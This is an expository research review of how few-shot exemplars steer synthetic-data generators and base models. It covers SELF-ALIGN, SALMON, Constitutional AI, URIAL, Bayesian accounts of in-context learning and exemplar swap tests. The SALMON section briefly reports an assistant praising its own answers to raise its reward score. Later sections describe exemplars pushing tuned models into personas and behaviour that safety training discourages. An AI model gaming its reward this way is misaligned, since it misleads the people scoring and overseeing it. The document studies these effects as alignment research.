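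How often the generator used each rule may also point to copying. For ordinary requests, it relied heavily on rules 5, 13 and 15, the same three rules as in the first turn of the sorting exemplar. That could be imitation, or it could reflect the many requests for programs and stories. For the 99,121 questions about gaps in knowledge, it relied more on rules 8 and 14. Rule 14 isn't named in any exemplar, so the generator could select a rule without an example of its use.

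### What the tests found in 2023

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on a public version of the "helpful, honest, harmless" comparisons from 2021. Each score is the share of items on which the model chose the better of two answers.

| | LLaMA-65B | Before verbose cloning | Final Dromedary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
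| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain is in harmlessness, which no exemplar demonstrates. Honesty, the subject of three exemplars, rose by two points, well within the margin of error for a category of about fifty items. If exemplars helped only with the subjects they cover, honesty should have gained more than harmlessness. Rule 1 may account for most of the harmlessness gain. The refusal template may also have helped by making refusals of any kind more likely. Or the prompt as a whole may have suggested a careful persona, as Askell and colleagues thought their fourteen conversations had done.

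TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Scoring models rated whether written answers were true and whether they were also informative. LLaMA-65B's answers were true 57% of the time and both true and informative 53% of the time. Before verbose cloning, Dromedary scored 74% and 57%. The gap between the two figures grew from 4 points to 17, so much of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that were true because they said little, as one would expect from a model trained on polite admissions of ignorance. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored 84% on both measures.

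Verbose cloning raised the share of true and informative answers to 61%, but lowered the share of true answers to 72% and the overall score on the 2021 comparisons by two points. Sun and colleagues call this loss the "verbose tax" and do not identify its cause. The final model still scored a record 69% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, ahead of GPT-4, although Sun and colleagues used a modified method to rank the options.

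In a test with GPT-4 as judge, Dromedary beat Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. Although Dromedary had already been trained on 359,000 records, the researchers added two more sample conversations to its prompt for this test to improve its answers. One of them came from Vicuna's project.

None of these results separates the effect of the exemplars from that of the principles. Sun and colleagues never ran the second stage with only the principles, only the exemplars, or five different exemplars. They list experiments that add or remove principles as future work, but don't propose the equivalent for exemplars. Dromedary's scores therefore measure the whole prompt and everything added later. The copied phrases are better evidence about the exemplars, but they show more about form than about values.

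### SALMON: a sixth exemplar, then reinforcement learning

The same group soon revised its exemplars. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used six exemplars and 17 principles to build Dromedary-2 on Meta's newer base model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They kept four of the five original questions and rewrote nearly all the answers.

The knowledge limit moved to September 2022, the date *Llama 2* (2023) gives for the model's pre-training data. The question about Zhiqing Sun became one about an anonymous person, with both question and answer in Chinese, to demonstrate a new rule on using the user's language. The alpaca answer no longer mentions Wikipedia or begins "here is what I know", and the weather answer no longer contains the slip "2. or by". In three of the answers, the assistant now says that the Self-Align team developed it. Rules 1, 4 and 14 still have no exemplar.

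The additional exemplar asks for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. Sun and colleagues took it from FastChat, the code project behind Vicuna. Its answer has a brief opening, eight numbered ideas and a closing reminder, and they chose it to encourage that structure of overview, details and summary. With the new prompt, they no longer needed verbose cloning, a training stage with 358,777 records. The borrowed exemplar may be why, but the other exemplars also changed, and Llama 2 was a stronger model with a context long enough for fuller answers.

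Sun and colleagues also replaced the requests that a model had written from 195 seeds with about 150,000 from existing datasets, 90,000 of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. That makes 25,000 requests for each of the six exemplars before any filtering. Thousands of people therefore helped choose the situations the data covers, which the exemplar count doesn't reflect.

SALMON then adds reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. First, the exemplar-trained model compares pairs of answers under one written principle at a time. A reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, with the relevant principles in its input as text. Some principles appear in reversed form, so that the reward model also learns to follow prohibitions. Training then adjusts the assistant $\pi$ to increase

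$$r(x, y, c) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$ under principles $c$. The second term penalises the assistant for moving away from $\pi_0$, the model that had learned from the exemplar-guided answers. This penalty is the only part of the formula that directly preserves the exemplars' influence, and $\beta$ was just 0.02.

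In this stage the researchers steered the model by writing rules. When the assistant began praising its own answers to raise its score, they added a principle telling the reward model to penalise such comments. They added two more principles against vague advice and needless teaching, and report that all three worked well.

A printed example shows an exemplar's habit disappearing after reinforcement learning. Before the training, when asked to speak as Elon Musk about going to Mars, Dromedary-2 begins "As an AI language model" and says it can't fully emulate a real person. Afterward, it begins "As Elon Musk, I believe". The structure of the birthday exemplar becomes more pronounced, with five numbered reasons and a paragraph that starts "In summary". But the reward also included a bonus for length, and one of the principles asked for a summary and key points, so this structure can't be attributed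 to the exemplar alone.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning and 7.37 after. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, trained on more than 27,000 demonstrations and 1.4 million human preference judgements, scored 6.88. Dromedary-2, built from Llama 2 with six exemplars and a page of rules, therefore roughly matched Meta's version on this test, but it trailed on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judged. Sun and colleagues list no preference judgements for their model, but they first trained its reward model on 320,000 existing comparisons, half of them human judgements that Anthropic had collected.

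In their results, the base Llama 2 model scored 0.91 for harmlessness on the 2021 comparisons without any assistant training. A few months earlier, Dromedary had needed the first three stages of SELF-ALIGN to reach the same score.

### The examples inside Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) combined principles and exemplars before SELF-ALIGN, but used the exemplars to shape the correction of an answer instead of the first draft. It starts with a model already trained on human judgements of helpfulness. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. A base model then trains on the rewritten answers.

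The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. The researchers fixed this by adding five examples in a uniform format to the prompt. They generated four revisions for each of 182,831 harmful requests, or roughly 146,000 revisions per example.

The examples were meant to set the format, but they also contain moral judgements. In one, the assistant has explained how to burn down a house for the insurance money, and the revision apologises and advises against it. Another corrects an answer that was too relaxed about sexual consent. Two leave the original answer unchanged because the critique finds nothing wrong, which shows the model that it needn't rewrite a good answer. In the fifth, about the orbit of Mercury, the critique sorts the claims by certainty, and the revision states the sound ones more firmly and drops a theorem that was "probably just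 wrong".

One of the unchanged answers replies to a user's complaint that poor people are self-entitled and live off taxpayers. The assistant calls this view "inherently biased and harmful" and argues for welfare and social programmes. The critique calls the answer thoughtful. Another author could have kept the objection to the generalisation but left out the policy argument, or asked what had prompted the complaint. The example presents one political stance, and a rather scolding tone, as needing no improvement.

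The researchers later found that models trained too long by their method could become overly harsh or fall back on stock reassurance, so they rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers. They attribute the problem to over-training, but nobody tested whether the welfare example contributed.

Exemplars appear again in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model chooses the less harmful of two answers and these choices train the reward model. In one version, the prompt includes hand-written examples with step-by-step reasoning. A program fills a blank in each example with a randomly chosen principle, but the reasoning below it doesn't change. In an example about weak points in the human body, that reasoning defines "harmless" as avoiding details on how to attack people. The examples therefore add their own standard to the principles that are supposed to guide the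 choice.

Anthropic's researchers varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. They also tested skipping the critique, which made little difference for large models. They didn't report a test that removed or replaced the examples showing the model what a good answer looks like, and neither did the SELF-ALIGN paper.

### Exemplars in recent pipelines

Some pipelines from 2025 and 2026, including those in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* and *Human or Synthetic?*, still put worked examples in the generator's prompt, but these examples only have to convey a kind of task or a style. The exemplars in SELF-ALIGN also had to show when an assistant should decline and how it should describe itself.

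## Why can a few examples move a generator so far, and when do they fail?

The fourteen conversations from 2021 and the five exemplars in SELF-ALIGN both steered base models. A base model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people and can continue a document the way almost any of them would. According to one explanation of in-context learning, the model uses exemplars to infer what kind of author is writing the document.

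### Exemplars as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word, although nobody trained it to complete such lists. During pre-training, it had to predict the next sentence in many biographies, which is easier for a model that can recognize that the text is a biography. The paper uses the word "concept" for the hidden property that a document's sentences share. A list of exemplars is unlike an ordinary document, since real biographies don't jump from Einstein to Gandhi, but its parts also share a concept, which the model can infer in the same way.

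They proved that this can work in a simplified setting where each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. If a language model has learned the distribution of these documents perfectly, its predictions approach the best possible ones as the prompt includes more exemplars. The proof requires each exemplar to provide more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between exemplars. Small networks they trained on this kind of synthetic text learned from examples in the prompt.

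The same reasoning applies to personas. Let $A$ be the persona that a developer wants and $B$ the one that the generator would otherwise adopt. After exemplars $e_1, \dots, e_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(A \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{p(B \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(e_i \mid A)}{p(e_i \mid B)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first term on the right is the prior odds, before any exemplars. Each remaining term is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an exemplar if $A$ wrote it divided by its probability if $B$ did. The table shows the odds of $A$ against $B$ for two invented values of the prior odds, assuming every exemplar has a likelihood ratio of 10.

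| Exemplars | Base model | Heavily trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 billion |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 million |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 million |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 9 | 1 million to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Five exemplars are therefore enough to make the base model write $A$ almost every time, but they have almost no effect on the assistant. If both followed the formula exactly, then in a run of 20,000 records the base model would write about 200 answers as $B$, and the assistant would write only about two as $A$. A sixth exemplar would hardly change the base model's output, because odds of 100 to 1 are already a probability of 99%.

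A ratio of 10 is small for a written answer. If each token is on average 5% more likely under $A$ than under $B$, a 200-token answer is about 17,000 times more likely under $A$. Xie and colleagues likewise proved that longer exemplars reduce the model's error.

But an exemplar only helps distinguish between personas that would have answered it differently. A thoughtful assistant and a careless one might both say that they have no live weather data, so SELF-ALIGN's weather exemplar reveals little about how its assistant should handle a bigoted question. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the concept, since no number of exemplars can raise the probability of a persona whose prior is zero.

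### When exemplars repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the exemplars are independent once the persona is fixed. Xie and colleagues point out that a language model violates this condition because everything earlier in a document affects its predictions. They use separators such as line breaks to treat the exemplars as nearly independent, with a limited error for each.

Five exemplars that one person writes in an afternoon are a harder case. If the first two begin with the same phrase, the second is weak evidence about the persona, since any persona might repeat an opening already on the page. The correct likelihood ratio for the second exemplar is $p(e_2 \mid e_1, A)/p(e_2 \mid e_1, B)$, which may be close to 1.

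Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for diminishing returns with the formula

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, $N$ is the number of exemplars, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly further exemplars lose force. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same exponent and attributes it to correlated observations. If $\alpha$ is one half and the first exemplar still has a ratio of 10, the base model in the table needs nine exemplars to reach even odds instead of three, and the assistant needs 81 instead of nine.

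Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on instruction-tuned models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each exemplar paired a question about whether the assistant would make a statement with the yes or no answer that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Assistant training discourages these personas. The model hardly changed at first, then switched quite suddenly, and had adopted each of the five main personas before the 128th exemplar. A 70-billion-parameter version began to match the personas after only a few exemplars.

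The result for the larger model suggests that odds of a billion to one are too pessimistic, at least for some personas. But the researchers chose these datasets partly because models learn them quickly. They also measured only the probability of a yes or no answer, and a model could agree with a narcissist's statements without writing like a narcissist.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with behaviour on held-out data. That is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that the model is doing Bayesian inference, because other S-shaped curves can look much the same. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three rivals on small models trained on synthetic text like that of Xie and colleagues. All four fitted the complete curves about equally well, but the Bayesian formula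 was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

### Three exemplars on a base model

Base models may need so few examples because they already behave much like assistants. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers written by a tuned Llama 2 and checked how its base version ranked each token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember". The differences were largest near the start of an answer, so the opening words of a sample answer may influence the generator more than the rest of it. Dromedary's tendency to begin answers with "As an AI language model" is consistent with this.

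Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with three exemplars and a page of rules. The sample questions are about renewable energy, a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The last answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests other ways to deal with the theft. All three answers have the same structure, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short conclusion.

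GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for Meta's tuned version, but the tuned version of the smaller Llama 2 7B did slightly better than its base version with URIAL.

A single exemplar was nearly enough for the 70-billion-parameter model. With only the renewable energy question and the rules, its average score rose from 3.33 to 4.62 and its safety score from 1.50 to 4.88. As with the 2021 prompt, the model showed caution that no exemplar demonstrated, but here the rules included an explicit instruction to be cautious. Lin and colleagues also tried exemplars in a plain style on Llama 2 7B, which scored 3.18 with them and 4.33 with URIAL. The plain version also lacked the rules, so the difference can't be attributed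 to style alone.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found URIAL less impressive on a wider range of models. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, while Meta's tuned version averaged 8.74. The base model of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned version scored 8.99. On first turns, the tuned version beat the base model with URIAL in all but two pairs, both from the original URIAL experiments.

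Part of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. When Mistral 7B always picked the most probable token and repetition was penalized, it scored 6.61 without exemplars, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The exemplars mattered more at other settings, where the base model often did badly without them but stayed fairly steady with them. This steadiness is useful in a generator because developers who want varied data usually allow some randomness.

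MT-Bench measures answer quality, including in mathematics and programming. A base model could adopt the intended persona completely and still score lower than a tuned model that reasons better. These scores are therefore stronger evidence of limits on how exemplars affect ability than on how they affect character.

URIAL was weakest on the second turn of a conversation, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.31. All three exemplars end after one answer, so they are also evidence that their author writes single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each exemplar, the score rose to 6.44.

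### Do the answers have to be right?

In classification and multiple-choice tasks, models can benefit from exemplars even when the labels are random. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 26 datasets of these tasks, for example deciding whether a tweet is hateful. The prompt normally contained sixteen exemplars. Replacing their correct labels with random ones lowered performance by no more than five percentage points, and it usually stayed well above the level without exemplars.

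Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the exemplars' sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Apparently, the models could already judge a tweet, and the exemplars showed what kind of text the input would be and which words to use as labels.

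This fits the Bayesian account if the ordinary meaning of the labels has a very high prior. Random labels don't support any consistent alternative, so the ordinary meaning remains the best guess. Even when every label was wrong, three of Min and colleagues' four set-ups kept at least 92% of the benefit of exemplars. More evidence can overcome such a prior. When Bigelow and colleagues switched the labels in a set of financial sentences, Llama 3.1 8B eventually used the new meanings, though it needed many more exemplars than for the personas.

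The findings are different for an assistant's answers. Zhao and colleagues made various changes to URIAL's exemplars and measured first-turn scores, then repeated the test with three further exemplars selected for good results. These are the scores for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
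| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Answers moved to the wrong questions | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Answers to questions of another type | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

Three sample answers alone worked almost as well as three complete question-answer pairs, so the answers carried most of the useful information. Answers paired with the wrong questions were usually worse than no exemplars, and six of these mismatched pairs did far more harm than three. This would be expected if each mismatched pair gave the generator more evidence that the writer it is imitating ignores the question.

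Sample answers of the right type but with the wrong content did much less damage than answers of the wrong type. This may be why a prompt can work despite small factual errors, like those in the 2021 conversations. The finding also means that a good score is weak evidence that the sample answers were sound.

### How many exemplars, and in what order?

Most of the benefit comes from the first few exemplars. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of exemplars from 0 to 16 while steering models towards personality and language traits. For broad traits, a few exemplars often gave most of the gain. For very specific targets, more exemplars helped less and sometimes made the result worse, possibly because the model also copies each one's surface quirks. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, first-turn scores improved up to about 20 exemplars and stopped improving by 30.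 Similarly, the contractors in the 2021 experiment only slightly preferred fourteen conversations to one.

The choice of exemplar can matter more than the number. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth exemplar for URIAL, and the best one raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as much as adding dozens at random. But they selected it on the same benchmark. On a second benchmark, the chosen fourth exemplar helped Llama but made Mistral slightly worse.

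When Lin and colleagues replaced all three of URIAL's exemplars with another set, the score barely changed, from 4.63 to 4.64. They took this as a sign that the method is robust. But an average quality score can't show whether the persona changed, since a frank adviser and a cautious one could both score 4.6.

With eight exemplars, including an added one about safety, Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its scores for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement all fell.

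A program can also choose different exemplars for every request. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) searched 9,716 question-and-answer pairs for those closest to each new request and put about nine of them into the prompt of the base model Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 78% of the time, up from 11% with no exemplars. Pairs chosen at random achieved 63%, so most of the gain didn't depend on relevance.

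One of Han's test requests was for a brutal insult with swearing. The model sometimes refused politely and sometimes complied with enthusiasm. Han found that the five closest exemplars were two refusals, one to a request for a dirty joke and one to a request for help with a curse, followed by three ordinary answers to harmless requests. Han suspected this mixture caused the inconsistency. In the Bayesian account, mixed evidence leaves two personas plausible, and the generator samples from both.

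Real models are sensitive to the order of exemplars, even though the formula implies that order shouldn't matter, since a product is the same in any order. Xie and colleagues saw the effect even in their small synthetic experiments. One plausible reason is that sentence order matters in ordinary text, so training on it wouldn't teach a model to treat a list of exemplars as unordered. Han put the most relevant exemplars last, next to the new request, but didn't test the opposite order.

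Layout also matters. When Zhao and colleagues added a line identifying which exemplars had one turn and which had two, second-turn scores improved in some cases and first-turn scores sometimes fell. A pipeline that always uses the same order and layout will repeat any such effect in every record. Shuffling the exemplars for each request would at least vary the effect across records.

### Base models and finished assistants

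Instruction tuning changes how a model uses examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of their tasks required a model to adapt to one individual, such as predicting someone's next survey answer from their previous ones. A generator does something similar when it infers an author's views from a few sample answers.

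The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. But on tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2. Tuned models can still use examples to recognise a task with a right answer, but examples are less effective at overriding their default predictions.

Accuracy often fell only slightly. On one set of survey answers, Gemma's accuracy went from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its confidence changed much more, and the tuned version often assigned a probability near 1 to an answer the person hadn't given.

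Sorensen and colleagues also tested the models as generators on 22 tasks that have many valid outputs. They drw 100 outputs per task and counted the different valid ones. With only a description of the task, the base models averaged 5.8 different valid outputs and the tuned models 11.7. Adding three exemplars raised the base models' average to 44.2 but the tuned models' to only 20.7. The base models needed exemplars to produce many valid outputs, but then wrote a much wider variety than the tuned models, which followed the description well but kept giving the same few answers.

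The researchers offer one explanation, which they didn't test, that tuning creates very strong priors. Arora and colleagues provide some support for this with a comparison of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on behaviour that safety training discourages. The training had made the behaviour less probable at the start, but examples were still as effective at teaching it. In the formula, only the prior odds had changed. A tuned model would then need more exemplars than a base model to reach the same point, and a pipeline that supplies only three or five may fall well short.

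Two studies of factual disagreement suggest that tuned models do not always resist the prompt. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested whether models accept a belief in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Base models generally accepted it at least as often as tuned ones, but the tuned version of Qwen3 8B agreed 18% more than the base version. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), tuned models resisted a short, unsupported contradiction but accepted a fluent false passage. If the same holds for personas, a few fully written sample answers may move an assistant further than many short ones. These studies did not test this with exemplars for a data generator. Among the tuned models that Bigelow and colleagues used, the largest needed the fewest examples, so results from small models may understate what exemplars can do with today's large assistants.

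Exemplars are also less necessary with a finished assistant, which already answers questions without them. Written instructions are evidence about the persona too, and they contribute their own factor to the odds. For a base model this factor can be small. URIAL's rules made no clear difference to Mistral's MT-Bench scores, although that benchmark hardly tests the cautious conduct that many of the rules describe. Instruction tuning is meant to make the factor large, so a developer who wants short, frank answers can often just ask for them.

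Suppose the company with four sample answers to everyday personal questions replaces its base model with a model already trained as an assistant. One sentence of instruction may now achieve most of what the exemplars did. The exemplars can still show what the company means by "frank", which the instruction leaves open. But if the assistant's training has made it almost certain to recommend a professional, four answers without a referral may not stop it from doing so. Much of the persona in the resulting 20,000 records would then come from the people who trained the assistant, and little from the staff member who wrote the exemplars.

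## How much does the dataset change when the exemplars change?

A company that has replaced its base model with a finished assistant has to change its four exemplar answers, generate the data again and compare the two datasets to learn how much the exemplars still matter. One dataset isn't enough, since its records may be frank because of the exemplars, a written instruction or the assistant's usual behavior.

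### A swap test

The company replaces one exemplar and compares the two answers to every request. The comparison only works if everything else stays the same: the generator, the principles, the requests, the sampling settings and the order of the exemplars. A program can count words and bulleted lists and estimate diversity from how similar the answers are to each other. A person, or a model with a rubric, has to read the answers to identify refusals and stances.

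The company should also generate the original dataset a second time, because random sampling makes any two runs differ a little. It should compare the records both before and after filtering, since a filter that favours one kind of answer can hide a difference caused by the exemplars.

Statisticians have a related test for training data. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes leave-one-out influence, which dates back to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. For a training set $D$, the influence of record $z_i$ on a test case $z$ is

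$$I(z_i, z) = L(z;\, \theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - L(z;\, \theta_D),$$

where $\theta_D$ are the weights of a model trained on all of $D$, and $\theta_{D \setminus z_i}$ are those of a model trained without $z_i$. A positive value means that the loss is higher without the record, so the record helped. Measuring this for each of $n$ records takes $n+1$ training runs.

The same test is much cheaper for exemplars, because nobody has to retrain anything. Let $\varphi(E)$ be some property of the data generated with the exemplars $E$, such as the share of answers that refer the user to a professional. The influence of exemplar $e_i$ is then

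$$\Delta_i = \varphi(E) - \varphi(E \setminus \{e_i\}).$$

Suppose three of the company's exemplars, about a job, a flatmate and a wedding, give short, frank advice. The fourth, about insomnia, is just as frank but recommends seeing a doctor. The company generates answers to the same 1,000 requests with five versions of the prompt, and runs the version with all four exemplars twice. The numbers in the table are invented.

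| Exemplars in the prompt | Average words | Uses a list | Clear recommendation | Referral to a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 62 | 4% | 81% | 22% |
| All four, second run | 63 | 5% | 80% | 23% |
| Without the job exemplar | 64 | 4% | 79% | 23% |
| Without the insomnia exemplar | 60 | 4% | 83% | 11% |
| Insomnia answer without the doctor | 61 | 4% | 84% | 7% |
| None | 190 | 71% | 35% | 48% |

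Deleting the insomnia exemplar lowers referrals by 11 percentage points, while two identical runs differ by one point. Rewriting the exemplar's answer to leave out the doctor lowers referrals further, to 7%, because the prompt then includes a health question that the assistant handles without a referral. Rewriting is also a better-controlled test than deletion, which shortens the prompt and moves the other exemplars.

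Leave-one-out testing underestimates the influence of exemplars that resemble each other, as several exemplars by one author probably will. Removing only the job exemplar lowers recommendations by two points, while removing all four exemplars lowers them by 46. The flatmate and wedding exemplars demonstrate the same frankness as the job exemplar, so they make up for its absence.

Averaging over different combinations of exemplars reduces this problem. Four exemplars have 16 subsets, including the empty one, so the company could run them all and compare the eight that include the job exemplar with the eight that don't. For a larger pool, it could run a random sample of subsets. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) uses influence estimates to rank the examples in a prompt, and compares this method with simpler criteria such as similarity. But it measures how the examples affect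 performance on set tasks, not how they affect a generated dataset.

### What the generator writes without exemplars

The last row of the table is the control, which shows what the generator does by default, without exemplars. Some methods build whole datasets this way. Magpie, for example, gives an instruction-tuned model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model writes a request and then answers it.

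A generator's default output also depends on other settings. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, had a small OpenAI model write software requirements from a description of their domain, format and other attributes. When they asked for 20 records per prompt instead of one, the average similarity between records fell by 22–28%. Classifiers trained on the data also improved, by 6 to 44 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who adds exemplars and changes the number of records per prompt at the same time could easily credit the exemplars with this improvement.

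The control is less useful for a base model, which may not answer at all without exemplars. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) use a better baseline in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*. They generate rows without examples, then put rows like these into the prompt as examples and generate again. The prompt has the same length and layout as one with outside examples, but its examples contain only what the model would have written anyway. The company could likewise use four of the assistant's own answers as exemplars and compare the resulting dataset with the one its hand-written exemplars produce.

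### Two early generators

The swap test assumes a fixed list of requests. In two influential pipelines from 2022, the generator also wrote the requests, so changing the exemplars could change the requests as well as the answers.

SELF-INSTRUCT used the base model GPT-3 as its generator. Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks with their labmates at the University of Washington, without consulting existing datasets. Each prompt contained eight tasks, six from the seeds and two from the model's earlier output. The model generated 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, with 82,439 worked examples.

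Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with the most similar seed by measuring the word sequences they shared. A "decent number" had little overlap, though the program had guaranteed some of this by discarding instructions that were too close to existing ones. Instructions with little overlap can also describe similar tasks. Asking whether a tweet is rude and asking whether a review is angry use different words, but both are requests to classify a text by tone.

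One of the researchers checked 200 records and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was correct in only 58%, and every part was valid in 54%. The examples were evidently better at getting GPT-3 to pose tasks than to solve them. The order of input and answer in the examples also affected what the model wrote. When it wrote the input first, its inputs for classification tasks tended to favour one answer. For a task about finding grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues reversed the order for classification tasks, so that the model chose the answer first and then wrote an input to fit.

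*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich et al., 2022) used far fewer examples, taking 15 from an existing collection and dividing them into five sets of three. Each prompt contained one set, numbered 1 to 3, followed by the heading for a fourth example. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 filled in the fourth, producing 68,478 records, or about 4,600 for each of the original 15. Honovich and colleagues estimate that writing 15 such examples takes about an hour.

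The tasks were surprisingly varied, ranging from correcting a muffin recipe to judging the design of an experiment. In a sample of 200, the researchers counted 117 kinds of task, 85 of which occurred only once. The dataset's inputs were also less similar to each other than those in the human-written collection that supplied the examples. But only 56.5% of the sample was correct. Wrong answers accounted for 21.5%, inputs that didn't fit the task for 17.5%, and incomprehensible instructions for the rest.

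The 15 exemplars had no direct influence on the answers, because the model answered each task in a separate step without them, relying on its earlier training. In a smaller test, students trained on data from the tuned model scored 48.7. When the original GPT-3 wrote the tasks and the tuned model answered them, the score was 44.2. When the original GPT-3 did both, it was 4.1, mainly because that model didn't stop writing at the right point. The exemplars were therefore enough for a base model to write useful tasks, but a tuned model was needed to answer them.

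The format of the exemplars spread through the whole dataset. Honovich and colleagues suspected that student models relied on that format, so they had a model rephrase the instructions more freely, using a few more examples. Adding the rephrased instructions to the training data raised the score on one outside benchmark from 42.0 to 50.7, but lowered it from 51.9 to 49.3 on the benchmark that shared the exemplars' format.

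### A real swap test

Honovich and colleagues also generated 2,000 records from each of the five sets separately and trained a student on each batch of records. Four students scored between 46.0 and 46.9 on held-out tasks, while the student trained on records from the fourth set scored 41.9.

The researchers traced the difference to one field in the template, labelled "Constraints", which lists the permitted outputs, such as "True" or "False". In the fourth set, only one of the three exemplars had constraints, and so did 31% of the generated records. In every other set, at least two of the three exemplars had constraints, and so did between 56% and 99% of the records. When the researchers removed the field from the whole pipeline in a separate test, the score fell from 46.9 to 41.7, close to the fourth set's score. The missing constraints therefore probably explain the low score, although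 the sets also demonstrated different tasks.

This is strong evidence that a small feature of the exemplars can pass into thousands of records at roughly the same rate. The similar scores of the other four sets are weaker evidence that the choice of exemplars doesn't matter, because they show only that the datasets were about equally useful for one benchmark. The datasets could still have differed in subject, tone or opinion.

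### Exemplars of different quality

Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the quality of their examples in *CRAFT Your Dataset*. In their method, the user writes 8 or 32 examples of a task. A search program finds similar documents among 383 million human-written texts, and a tuned version of Mistral 7B turns each document it finds into a training record. Each prompt contains three of the user's examples, chosen at random.

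They compared examples they had carefully written themselves, examples from the benchmark's training data, and uncorrected examples written by Mistral. For questions about medicine and common sense, the students' accuracy differed by only about one point across the three sources. For summaries, the carefully written examples led by nine points in smaller datasets, but the gap narrowed as the dataset grew to 25,000 records. The Mistral examples resemble the baseline that Recasens and colleagues recommend, since the same model wrote the examples and the data. For these tasks, people's examples added little to what the generator could supply.

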